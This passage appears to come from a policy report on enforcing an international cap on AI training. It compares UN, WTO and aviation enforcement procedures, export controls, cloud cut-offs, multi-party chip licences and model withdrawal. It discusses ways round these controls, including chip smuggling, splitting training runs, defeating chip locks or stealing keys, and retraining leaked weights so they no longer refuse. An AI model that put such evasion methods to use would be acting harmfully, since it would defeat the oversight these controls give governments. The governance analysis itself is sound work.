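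A week later the United States asked the Council to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year. The draft again won 11 votes, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, but this time the veto applied, and Russia and China used it. Mehr News Agency's *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions* reports that the Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, called the committee itself "illegitimate". The British ambassador replied that the sanctions stayed fully in force and bound every UN member. She compared the veto with Russia's in March 2024, which ended 14 years of expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea.

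That was still the position on 2 December, when Iran's mission to the UN objected to a new report by the Secretary-General on Resolution 2231 because it said the resolution had expired, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*. Britain treats the sanctions as law while Russia does not recognise them, so an exporter's legal position depends on which government it answers to.

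A veto blocks new Council decisions, so whatever was already due to happen goes ahead. Russia and China could not remove the sanctions, which had no end date, but either could end the monitors' mandate by vetoing its renewal. An AI treaty that copied the snapback would also need to make the inspectors' mandate permanent. Otherwise, a single hostile state could end the inspections and leave the sanctions in place with nobody checking compliance.

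### Authorised retaliation in trade

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not decide for themselves that another member has broken a trade agreement. Article 23 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO treaty on procedure, requires them to use the organisation's own process, and to obtain authorisation before suspending any of their obligations in response.

At the World Trade Organization, the member whose trade has suffered starts the case. A panel of independent experts hears both sides, and either side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven of whom three hear each case. All members then meet as the Dispute Settlement Body and adopt the ruling unless they unanimously reject it, a rule called reverse consensus. If the loser does not comply within a reasonable time and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner may ask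 for permission to retaliate, normally by raising tariffs. The same rule applies to that request.

Article 22 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding requires retaliation to be "equivalent" to the harm. If the losing party thinks the proposed amount is too high, it can have arbitrators set the amount, and their decision is final. The winning party should retaliate in the same sector of trade if that is practicable. Otherwise it may retaliate in another sector or under another WTO agreement, which helps small countries.

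In 2007, World Trade Organization arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to suspend obligations to protect American intellectual property, worth up to $21 million a year, in response to American restrictions on online gambling. Antigua imports too little for higher tariffs to have troubled the United States. It received formal permission in 2013, then held off using it for years. A small country that joins an AI treaty but has no chips to withhold might want a similar right to withhold something else.

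Under the WTO's timetable, a dispute should take no more than 12 months from the creation of the panel to the end of an appeal. The loser may then have around 15 months to comply, and arbitration over the amount of retaliation should end within 60 days after that. Even if everybody keeps to these limits, retaliation may not begin until about 29 months after the panel is created. In urgent cases, such as those about perishable goods, the panel aims to report in three months. Lecture slides from the WTO Chairs Programme (2024) describe the system as faster than any other and report a high rate of compliance in the disputes it decides. The claim about speed may well be true among international courts, but it does not show that the system could handle an emergency.

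The Airbus case took 15 years from complaint to tariffs, much longer than 29 months. The United States complained in October 2004 about European subsidies to the aircraft maker. It won on important points in 2011, and the two sides then argued for years over whether Europe had complied. On 2 October 2019 arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate by about $7.5 billion a year, the largest award in the organisation's history. They based the amount on the business Boeing had lost, applying a separate agreement on subsidies that requires countermeasures to be "commensurate" with the adverse effects. The members authorised the retaliation on 14 October, and the tariffs began four days later.

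The $7.5 billion was a limit on the trade restrictions the United States could impose on Europe, not a fine, and it did not compensate for sales lost in earlier years. A state that breaks a trade rule for a decade and then complies may therefore face no penalty. That would be a serious flaw in a rule about training runs that last three days. The treaty would have to treat keeping the finished model as a continuing breach, because otherwise the breach would always be over before a penalty could take effect.

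Retaliation also hurt producers who had received none of the subsidies. The United States raised tariffs on European aircraft, but also on cheese, whisky and olives. Such tariffs can work because angry farmers put pressure on their government. But a government that regards its leading AI company as essential to national security might well accept the harm to farmers. The requirement that retaliation be equivalent to the harm would also be difficult to apply to a breach of an AI cap, which may cause no measurable loss.

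Since December 2019 the losing side in a dispute has also been able to block the whole process. Appointing judges to the Appellate Body takes ordinary consensus, so any one member can refuse. The United States blocked new appointments from 2017 because it believed the judges had exceeded their powers, and two years later too few remained to hear a case. Under Article 16, members cannot consider a panel's ruling until any appeal has ended. The Appellate Body now has no judges, so if the loser appeals, the appeal never ends. The ruling then never becomes binding, and the winner never reaches the stage of asking to retaliate. In January 2023 the United States appealed in this way against the rulings on its steel and aluminium tariffs.

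The other members have two partial remedies. The European Union, China, Japan and others have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators under Article 25, and the usual rules on retaliation apply to the arbitrators' awards. The United States has not joined. In 2021 the European Union also changed its law so that it could retaliate unilaterally when an opponent blocked a case by appealing. This is a return to a form of the self-help that Article 23 was meant to end.

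Members could not use the existing trade courts to enforce an AI cap. In 2006 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the trade exception for measures that secure compliance with laws does not cover measures to enforce another state's treaty obligations. It reasoned that members could otherwise also punish breaches of the trade agreements on their own judgement. An AI treaty would need its own panels and a way to appoint them that no single member could block.

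### Closing the sky to an airline

An airline that flies abroad needs the consent of every state it flies over. Other governments can therefore stop it without entering its home country, as they can a developer that rents foreign data centres or buys foreign chips. The 1944 Chicago Convention sets the rules for civil aviation between its 193 member states. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) administers it through a Council of 36 states.

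If two states disagree over the Convention and cannot settle it by negotiation, either can take the dispute to the Council. Article 84 bars Council members from voting on a dispute they are party to. The loser has 60 days to give notice of an appeal to an arbitral tribunal or to what is now the International Court of Justice, and the decision on appeal is final. If the Council later decides that an airline is not conforming to the final decision, Article 87 obliges every state in the Convention to keep that airline out of its airspace. If a state is in default, Article 88 requires the Assembly, in which all members sit, to suspend that state's vote.

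Article 87 of the Chicago Convention requires every party to close its airspace to an airline that the ICAO Council has decided is defying a final ruling. This binds even states with no interest in the dispute, whereas trade law lets only the winner of a case retaliate. The ban also applies only to the airline at fault, while trade retaliation can hurt unrelated businesses such as cheesemakers. Each state has agreed to the ban in advance and enforces it within its own territory, so none has to send aircraft or inspectors abroad. An AI treaty could use almost the same wording, with each party agreeing not to let a developer use data centres in its territory once the treaty's council had decided that the developer was defying a final ruling.

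Two of the Convention's procedural rules would also be useful for AI. Under Article 86, an appeal normally suspends the Council's decision, but a decision on whether an international airline is operating in conformity with the Convention stays in effect during the appeal unless the Council decides otherwise. A similar rule for AI would keep a developer's chips off during the appeal. Article 85 prevents a state from stalling an arbitration by refusing to name an arbitrator, because the President of the Council names one after three months. If a similar default had applied to the appointment of trade judges, the United States could not have emptied the Appellate Body by objecting.

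The Convention's enforcement record is much weaker than its text suggests. The Council first ruled on the merits of a dispute in May 2025, more than 80 years after states signed the Convention. In a case brought by Australia and the Netherlands in March 2022, it found that Russia had violated the Convention over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which killed 298 people in 2014. Russia's appeal to the International Court of Justice in September 2025 suspended the decision. Article 87 requires a final ruling, so there has almost certainly been nothing for it to enforce. The MH17 case would not have tested Article 87 anyway, because it concerned a missile and not an airline's conduct.

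Earlier disputes ended in settlements or stalled over whether the Council could hear them. In June 2017 four Arab states closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar applied to the Council that October. Arguments over jurisdiction alone lasted until July 2020, and the states settled in January 2021 without a ruling on the closure. Council members are governments, and many prefer not to offend a trading partner by judging it. They can abstain instead, which has the same effect as voting no because a decision needs yes votes from a majority of all 36 members, or at least 19.

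States close their airspace without asking the Council. The Convention lets them restrict flights for military or safety reasons if they treat foreign and domestic airlines' scheduled international flights alike, and gives them more freedom in a national emergency. *Coercive Diplomacy in the Skies* (2022) warns that some governments use alleged security concerns as cover for political aims.

In May 2021 Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight to Minsk and arrested a journalist on board. Twelve days later the European Union closed its airspace and airports to all Belarusian airlines. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization did not condemn Belarus until July 2022, after an investigation. The Union acted quickly because its members agreed, Belarus had no vote, and the main facts were hardly in doubt. A group of chip-supplying states could act just as fast against a developer.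 But the Union's ban also applied to airlines that had played no part in the diversion, and it relied on the Union's own judgement of the case.

### Parts for an AI procedure

| Procedure | Who starts it | Who decides | Time taken | What it authorises | Who carries it out | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Any UN member or the Secretary-General | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Four days for the embargo on Iraq in 1990, often never | Sanctions or force | UN members | Vetoes, disputed mandates |
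| IAEA referral | Inspectors, through the Director General | Majority of the Board | 454 days from finding to report | A report to the Security Council | Nobody until the Council acts | Delay, then the veto |
| Snapback on Iran | One participant in the nuclear deal | Nobody, unless the Council votes to keep the relief | 30 days | The return of earlier sanctions | UN members | Nobody could rule on the trigger |
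| WTO retaliation | The injured member | A panel and arbitrators, then reverse consensus | About 29 months on paper, 15 years for Airbus | Tariffs up to a set amount | The injured member alone | Appeals to a court with no judges |
| Chicago Convention, Article 87 | A state in the dispute | The ICAO Council without the parties, subject to appeal | No limit, 38 months for the first ruling | Closed airspace for one airline | All 193 parties | No final ruling to enforce |

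In their current form, none of these procedures could stop a fast training run. The aviation rule has the best target and spreads the duty most widely, but it applies only after every appeal is over. The snapback has the best sequence, because the parties agree the penalty beforehand and it takes effect without a further decision. Al Ramiah and colleagues make a related comparison with income tax. Most governments require employers to withhold the tax from wages, then collect any remainder themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues want licences and limits built into chips to work similarly, by blocking most unauthorised runs before a regulator has to punish anyone.

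A treaty could combine the two by listing in advance the services that parties must withhold from a developer in breach, such as chip deliveries and rented computing power. The duty would start within hours of a trigger. A technical finding by the secretariat that a cluster has passed the permitted total would be a safer trigger than a government's belief that a developer is in breach. A government's belief was enough for the snapback, but here rivals would be tempted to use it against each other's companies. The treaty should also appoint a panel, perhaps of three jurists, to rule within two or three days on whether the trigger was valid. If the parties could not agree on a jurist, the head of the secretariat would choose one.

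A deadlock in the council would then be harder to handle. The ten-day freeze discussed earlier would lapse, favouring the developer, while a snapback rule would keep the chips off, favouring the accuser. A treaty could sensibly use both rules in turn, letting the freeze lapse by default while the only evidence is a monitor's reading and continuing it by default once inspectors have confirmed the breach at the site.

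As in trade law, arbitrators could reduce a measure that went too far, though they would need to judge it by something other than lost sales. Limiting the ban to the developer's large clusters, for instance, would let the developer keep serving customers with models it had trained lawfully, and would make governments more willing to join in.

These measures work best against a developer that depends on other countries. Article 87 could not affect an airline that flew only domestic routes, and a similar rule would have little effect on a company that trained on chips it already owned, in a data centre at home, with its government's support. Other states would have to restrict that developer's future supplies or persuade its government to act.

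## Cutting off computing power

There are three ways to cut off computing power. Suppliers can stop selling chips to a developer, cloud companies can stop renting chips to it, or someone can switch off the chips it already has. Governments already block chip sales, but a developer that cannot buy new chips can keep training on its old ones. Switching off installed chips would disrupt a training run in progress far more, but currently hardly anyone except the owner and the local government can do it.

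### Refusing to sell chips

Every frontier chip depends on a few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Either the Netherlands or Taiwan could therefore hold up the world's production of new frontier chips alone, whereas a memory embargo would need South Korea and the United States to act together. A ban on finished chips stops deliveries within days, but a ban on ASML's machines would take years to have much effect because factories keep using the machines they own.

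The US government has used these dependencies more than any other government. In October 2022 its Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to China. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims control over goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so TSMC may need permission from Washington to ship a chip from Taiwan to China. A company that ships without permission risks fines, prosecution and the loss of its American suppliers. The United States alone decides which buyers are dangerous, where to set the performance limit and who gets a licence.

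An order to cut off a developer's chip supply can work slowly. In May 2020 the United States extended its export controls on Huawei, a Chinese technology company, to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs, but it allowed 120 days for orders already in production. Huawei stockpiled chips until TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, stopped supplying it that September. Its phone business then shrank sharply, but in August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. During a 120-day delay, a developer that already had 10,000 chips could complete about 41 training runs of 10^24 FLOP without receiving any more.

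America's allies joined its export controls later and only in part. Japan's restrictions on chipmaking equipment took effect in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September, nine and eleven months after the American ones. Chinese factories stocked up on equipment in the meantime, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. When the United States widened the foreign direct product rule for equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which ran their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption gave allies a reason to pass their own rules, because they would keep the power to license their own companies' exports.

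Buyers have found ways round the controls. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 chips to fall just under the 2022 limits, and sold them lawfully in China until the United States changed the limits a year later. Smugglers and front companies have moved other chips through third countries. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the engineer Samar Ansari rates 20 ways of controlling chips and cites an assessment that the controls have mostly worked and that diversion is small. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which excessively strict controls backfire by speeding up the target's own chip industry.

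Export controls also hurt companies that broke no rule. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the United States began in April 2025 to require a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Many of the Chinese companies that lost access only wanted to run finished models.

By late 2026 the United States allowed some sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 under licence, as VOA notes, while the rules of 16 November tightened access to advanced chips generally. Trump had announced the H200 sales in December 2025 in return for a quarter of the proceeds. A restriction that a government will lift for money is hard to present as law enforcement. If the United States later stopped H200 sales in response to a breach of an AI cap, China could reasonably ask whether the real aim was a better price, and so could the other suppliers whose help the United States would need.

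### Suppliers that consult first

Suppliers can reduce that suspicion by discussing the evidence together before they stop selling. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments, including the United States, Russia and China. It was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Members decide by consensus, and their guidelines are political commitments, not binding law.

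Under the guidelines, a member that believes a buyer has broken its undertakings, for example by ending international inspections, consults the others promptly. Together they establish whether the violation happened and how serious it is. Meanwhile, no member should undermine the measures that others may take, and each should consider suspending its deliveries. They then try to agree on a response, which can include ending nuclear trade with the buyer. Under a separate rule for goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, if one member has refused a sale, another should not approve essentially the same sale without consulting it first.

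Chip suppliers could adopt nearly the same procedure. Suspending deliveries during the consultations would prevent the buyer from benefiting from the delay, and the rule on refused sales would stop one supplier from profiting when another refused a sale. Taiwan and South Korea would also get a say in restrictions that American law now imposes on their companies. However, if decisions required consensus, a single supplier could block a common response, although the others could still stop their own sales where no treaty obliged them to continue. Members also interpret their promises to suit themselves. After joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, China built more reactors in Pakistan, which the group's guidelines would normally have ruled out, and argued that an older agreement covered them.

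A supplier group of this kind only coordinates its members' actions. It would become an authorising body if a treaty made its decisions binding, or let members break other commitments to carry them out.

### Closing a cloud account

A cloud company can stop a customer's training run within minutes of deciding to do so. Ansari counts this among the measures that work today, since providers already suspend accounts routinely. Their contracts usually allow it, and a government can force it through sanctions, export rules or a direct order. Either the provider's home government or the government of the country where the machines are located may step in, and the two may disagree.

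The effects can also reach a third country. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refining company partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although neither India nor the United States had imposed those sanctions. Many of the employees who lost their email may have had nothing to do with Russian oil. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

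Closing a developer's whole account would likewise hurt its customers, so an authorising body could order the provider to suspend only the prohibited training run. As in the interim freeze, the provider should keep the partly trained model and the logs, because handing them back would let the developer resume training elsewhere.

A cloud customer with enough warning can leave before it is cut off. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft reviewed the matter and disabled services to the unit seven weeks later, but by then the unit had reportedly moved the data. A council that debates in public before ordering a cloud cut-off would give a developer the same chance to move.

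A developer can also split its work among providers. At the speed assumed earlier, 10^22 FLOP takes about 6,900 chip-hours, or 290 chips for a day, which looks like an ordinary order. Ansari describes an analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, which suggests that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, as 58 runs of that size. The pieces would still have to exchange results to produce a single model. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) over ordinary internet connections, but nobody knows whether such methods can produce models that match the most advanced ones. Providers could detect the splitting if they compared each customer's total computing use, but few competitors share such information willingly.

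Drafters have given cloud computing little attention. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two require providers to check who their customers are, and only the MIRI draft restricts cloud access for states that have not joined. For years American rules controlled the shipment of chips but mostly not their use from abroad, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy at home. The November 2026 rules are partly meant to stop such rentals.

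### How a multi-party licence works

The host state can cut the power to a developer's chips. If it protects the developer instead, other states have no lawful way to cut the power, so several researchers propose building an off switch into the chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest chips that use signal delays to estimate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and lock if they are in the wrong country. They also suggest requiring chips to get regular digital permission to keep running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such permissions to temporary passwords, each of which unlocks a set amount of work.

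The fullest design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. With several parties signing, it would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer fixes the parties' public keys into the chip's circuits, and each party keeps a matching private key. A party uses its private key to sign a licence. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but cannot forge it.
2. The chip generates a long random number, and the owner passes it to the parties.
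3. Each party that agrees signs a licence containing that number and an allowance of work or time.
4. The chip checks the signatures and the number, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence or borrow one from another chip. If enough parties have signed, the chip adds the allowance to its balance.
5. The balance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until the owner brings a new licence.

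Petrie proposes putting thousands of small circuits in each chip. Each circuit would check licences independently and control a small but essential part of the chip's work. Anyone trying to use the chip without permission would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts they control. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 such circuits would take up roughly 0.5 per cent of an H100.

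The parties can split a single private key into shares so that any three of five holders can together produce one valid signature. Nobody holds the whole key, and the chip does not have to count signatures. The parties can later divide the key again to admit a new member, which would be impossible if the factory had fixed five separate keys into the chip. But former members may keep their old shares, and three of them could still sign. *Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the signing key is the real authority over the chip, so drafters should settle who keeps it as carefully as they settle the voting rules.

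The length of a licence determines how soon a refusal to renew it takes effect. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which an H100 would use in about a week. In that time, 10,000 chips could complete more than two training runs of 10^24 FLOP. Daily licences would cut this to about a third of a run, though the largest clusters could still exceed the cap within a day.

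If licences are short, a broken connection would soon stop lawful work, so Petrie recommends that they last for days. Signers could instead issue licences of a few hours to the largest data centres, which can afford reliable connections, and longer ones to everybody else.

### Who can halt the chips

If each of n parties holds one signature and k of them must sign, any n − k + 1 parties can halt the chips by refusing. For five parties this gives:

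| Signatures required | Parties that must refuse to halt the chips | Parties that can be absent while the chips run | Keys a thief must steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss requiring signatures from all blocs of states, which would give each bloc a veto it could use to disable much of the others' computing power. They do not expect states to use this veto regularly, but a state falling behind in AI could threaten to use it unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology.

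Aarne and Petrie also describe the opposite arrangement, in which any one major state's signature keeps a chip running, so all the major states would have to agree to disable it. This protects each of them from abuse by the others, but it also protects a guilty state. After a real breach, China or the United States could keep signing licences indefinitely for the chips on its own territory. A one-signature rule would still work against smugglers, or against a company that no major state was willing to defend.

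Requiring three of five signatures is a compromise in which no party can halt the chips or keep them running on its own. The United States and China would probably resist it for the same reason they would resist losing a veto in a council. A state could also hold several signatures. Aarne and Petrie write that if a measure requires k of n signatures, a state holding n − k of them can block it alone, but the state needs n − k + 1. When three of five are required, a state holding two leaves three for the others, which is enough to pass the measure.

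Because each licence is for a particular chip, a party could renew the licences for its own country's chips while refusing to renew its rival's. The rival would presumably retaliate in the same way, so either both would lose their computing power or neither would. The parties could prevent selective refusals by always signing a single licence that covers every chip in the world, but then they could not cut off one developer alone.

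### Letting a licence lapse or ordering a shutdown

Suppose two of the five parties want to stop a cluster, two want it to run, and the fifth is undecided. If the chips need a licence signed by three parties to keep running, they stop when the current licence expires, but if a shutdown command needs three signatures, they keep running. The developer and its supporters therefore have to win the vote under a licence system, while its accusers have to win it under a shutdown system.

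Petrie prefers licences to shutdown commands because a command might never reach a chip if its owner shields it from radio signals and keeps it off the internet. A chip that needs licences will stop anyway once its allowance runs out.

The political difference may be smaller than it looks, because computers would renew most licences automatically and an official would intervene only to refuse. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 checking circuits each and two licences per circuit per day, which comes to two billion licences a day. To the official, stopping the renewals would feel much like ordering a shutdown. The treaty should therefore specify whether a party may stop signing on its own judgement or only after the council has voted. The chips would stop in either case if enough parties refused, but if the treaty required a vote, refusing without one would itself be a breach.

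Different decisions can also have different thresholds. Aarne and Petrie apply this to the rules that a chip enforces, such as a cap on training. In their basic scheme, all the major states must sign a change to the rules, and each set of rules expires after perhaps three months. If the states cannot agree on a new set, a majority can extend the current one, so no single state can halt every chip by withholding its signature. A licensing system could similarly let any one party renew permission to run finished models but require four signatures out of five for a large training run.

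### What engineers could deliver, and when

In April 2026, Ansari rated export controls and cloud cut-offs as immediately deployable. Off-switches inside chips still needed research and development. Multi-party control of training runs was speculative and had no prototype. Nobody had worked out who would hold the keys or what should happen if a party did not respond.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such locks, and that chips containing them would take about four more years to spread widely enough. If work began in December 2026, the locks would be in general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The companies would also have to be willing to build them, or governments would have to require them to.

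In 2024 Petrie was much more optimistic about a weaker version. Nvidia's published documents suggest that the H100 already checks whether its built-in software, or firmware, is genuine and blocks a return to older versions. A firmware update could therefore add licences to chips already in use, perhaps within a year. Intel has set a commercial precedent by selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock later. Ansari describes one scheme that would cut an unlicensed chip's performance to 1 per cent of normal instead of stopping the chip.

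Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include firmware licences, and four include kill switches (mechanisms for shutting chips down from outside). In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) cites Aarne and Petrie, as well as Scher and Thiergart, for a future in which states hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any state can halt development by withholding the keys it holds. Finke hopes for such a system but plans for an agreement without it, and expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. For any agreement that states might sign before about 2032, it is safer to assume that the system will not be available.

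### Abuse and hostage-taking

A government with a key could use it to punish a trading partner or silence its critics. With three major states and a majority rule, any two could threaten to shut down the third unless it gave them what they wanted. A state that had secretly unlocked its own chips would have even more to gain, because it could refuse to sign for everyone else's chips and carry on developing AI alone.

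Aarne and Petrie suggest some safeguards besides the choice of threshold. Only specialised AI chips would carry the lock, not personal phones or computers. A small cluster with slow outside connections could always run, whatever the parties decided. The parties could also permanently approve certain uses, such as running models already judged safe. A hospital's diagnostic system could then keep running while a dispute over training continued. Aarne and Petrie admit that such guaranteed permissions would be very difficult to build into early versions.

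### Flaws and stolen keys

A lock can also fail. In 2021 Nvidia limited how well one of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally removed the limit with software released within weeks of the card's launch. Somebody who finds a similar flaw in an AI lock could unlock thousands of chips with one software file, whereas someone attacking the chips physically would have to tamper with each one separately.

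Petrie's redundant circuits are meant to make a physical attack too laborious to repeat on 10,000 chips. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per circuit leave enough room for defences against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Ansari thinks a better standard is that tampering should cost companies more than compliance does, and should leave traces that inspectors can find when a state does it. Attackers could also steal the keys. The signature threshold helps protect against this, and using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage. Backup copies protect against losing a key but give thieves more chances to steal it.

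A secret flaw could even make an agreement less stable than one with no locks at all. Aarne and Petrie give a value of 1 to keeping the present balance of power, W to winning an AI race, and zero to losing the race or suffering a catastrophe. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins the race if it does not, breaking the agreement pays only when:

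W × (1 − p) × q > 1

With p at 10 per cent, q would have to exceed 74 per cent if winning is worth 1.5 (W = 1.5), or 56 per cent if it is worth 2. A state that had unlocked its own chips while its rivals' stayed locked might well believe its chance of winning was that high. If the agreement relied only on inspections, the rivals could respond the day they discovered the breach. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, provided verification is enough to deal with the underlying risks.

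### Nvidia and the alleged kill switch

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip. It cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It did not publish technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a few days later that they had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers would exploit them. He compared the idea with the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

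Reber's argument is most persuasive against a switch that one company or government controls. A multi-party licence would be public, and no single government would need to control it. But Chinese officials would still have to believe that an American company had built exactly the published design, with no additional switch, and the dispute shows that this belief is easily lost.

Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to earn trust. Countries could design the security parts together and justify each choice to one another. Alternatively, two blocs could each supply a security processor, and a chip would lock itself if their outputs did not match. Inspectors could also take apart one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random, which would give them a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered chips. They would almost certainly detect a batch of 10,000.

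Concerns about sovereignty are harder to address than suspicion. Most countries import their AI chips, so they would be letting foreign governments decide whether their data centres run. Aarne and Petrie propose that smaller states share a key as a bloc, which would give them some influence but do little to protect any one of them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) identifies adoption, not technology, as the main obstacle to governing AI through hardware, and suggests that development banks and other funds subsidise locked chips for health systems, farming advice and schools. That would help poorer countries, but a frontier developer would not accept a lock for a discount. Letting companies sell locked chips to customers whom export controls now exclude, as Petrie proposes, seems a stronger inducement, but it works only while those customers cannot buy comparable chips without a lock.

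### Chips without a lock

None of this affects the millions of chips already in use unless their owners install new firmware. A government can require domestic companies to install it, and a manufacturer can make it a condition of its warranty. Neither has much influence over a developer whose own state is helping it to break the agreement. The world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would be enough for about 2,000 clusters of 10,000 chips, and each cluster might reach the cap within days.

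New chips will gradually outnumber the old ones. If the total number of chips doubled every year and nobody scrapped any, today's chips would make up about 6 per cent of the total after four years. But whether unlocked chips could be used to breach a limit fixed in FLOP depends on their number, not their share. Until the old chips wear out, other governments would need some physical control over them.

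Scher and Thiergart see promise in restricting the connections between chips. Inspectors could keep fast links within groups of 128 chips and allow only slow links out of each group. The slow links could carry text answers to customers but would be too slow for ordinary large-scale training. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, but inspectors would need access to the building. The restriction also becomes less effective as developers learn to train models over slower connections.

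Where doubts remain, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the operator of a monitored data centre cut its power. One switch can then stop every chip in the building, whatever its age or firmware. An authorising body could use this method as soon as a treaty entered into force, years before any lock was ready. States would first need to have moved their chips into monitored buildings, and inspectors would need to be able to confirm that the power was off.

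## Restricting access to models

An authorising body can still limit who uses a model after a developer has finished a prohibited training run, when switching off the developer's chips can no longer prevent the model from being created. It can order the developer to withdraw the model entirely or to refuse only certain users, such as a sanctioned company or the citizens of a particular state. It can also order other AI companies to refuse the developer as a customer, so that its engineers lose the outside models they use to write and check code.

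An order to withdraw a model cuts the developer's income and stops the public from using it, but the developer still has the weights and can keep using them in its own research unless the order also forbids that. Barring particular users makes sense when the model is lawful and only some customers are dangerous, but the provider must know who its customers are. Denying the developer access to other firms' models slows its next project and hinders distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. A rival may also cut off access without an order by closing the developer's account.

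### Hosted models and published weights

A hosted model's weights stay on servers under the developer's control. To withdraw the model, the developer sets those servers to refuse requests and has any cloud companies that resell the model do the same. This takes hours at most. The developer can also restrict the model in part by adding a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks certain ones, such as those about cyberattacks. Customers keep whatever they have already received, including attack code and any answers they saved for distillation (training another model on those answers).

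Model weights are hard to withdraw once published. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters, and about a week later somebody posted them on an internet forum. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies kept spreading. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version takes up 130 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can download in about 17 minutes. Users can also retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Retraining changes the file, so websites cannot find the altered copy by simply comparing it with the original.

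In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order covered DeepSeek's own service but not the weights of its R1 model, which the company had published ten days earlier and which anyone in Italy could still download.

An authority can try to recall published weights by making large websites remove them, forbidding cloud companies to run them and fining businesses that use them. This would end most open commercial use but would not stop a determined group with its own hardware. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would just fit in the memory of 13 H100 chips. The MIRI draft requires states to declare only clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, so the group could run the model without breaking that rule. An interim freeze should therefore bar the developer from publishing or transferring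 the weights, as well as from continuing training.

### The American order of 12 June 2026

The US government has shown how quickly one state can withdraw a hosted model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for cyber defence.

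Three days later the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to export either model to any destination or any "foreign person", wherever they were. The requirement covered foreign employees at Anthropic's American offices, except permanent residents.

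The letter did not enforce an agreed limit, since Anthropic had broken no cap and no treaty or international body was involved. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received approval to deploy it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Better identity checks would have allowed a narrower response, but they would have had to cover people who used the models indirectly. National Law Review (2026) warned businesses that a sales platform, a coding tool or an automated agent might send requests to the models on behalf of foreign staff who had never opened an Anthropic account. A treaty meant to bar particular users without cutting off everyone else has to require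 such checks before a dispute starts.

### The legal authority

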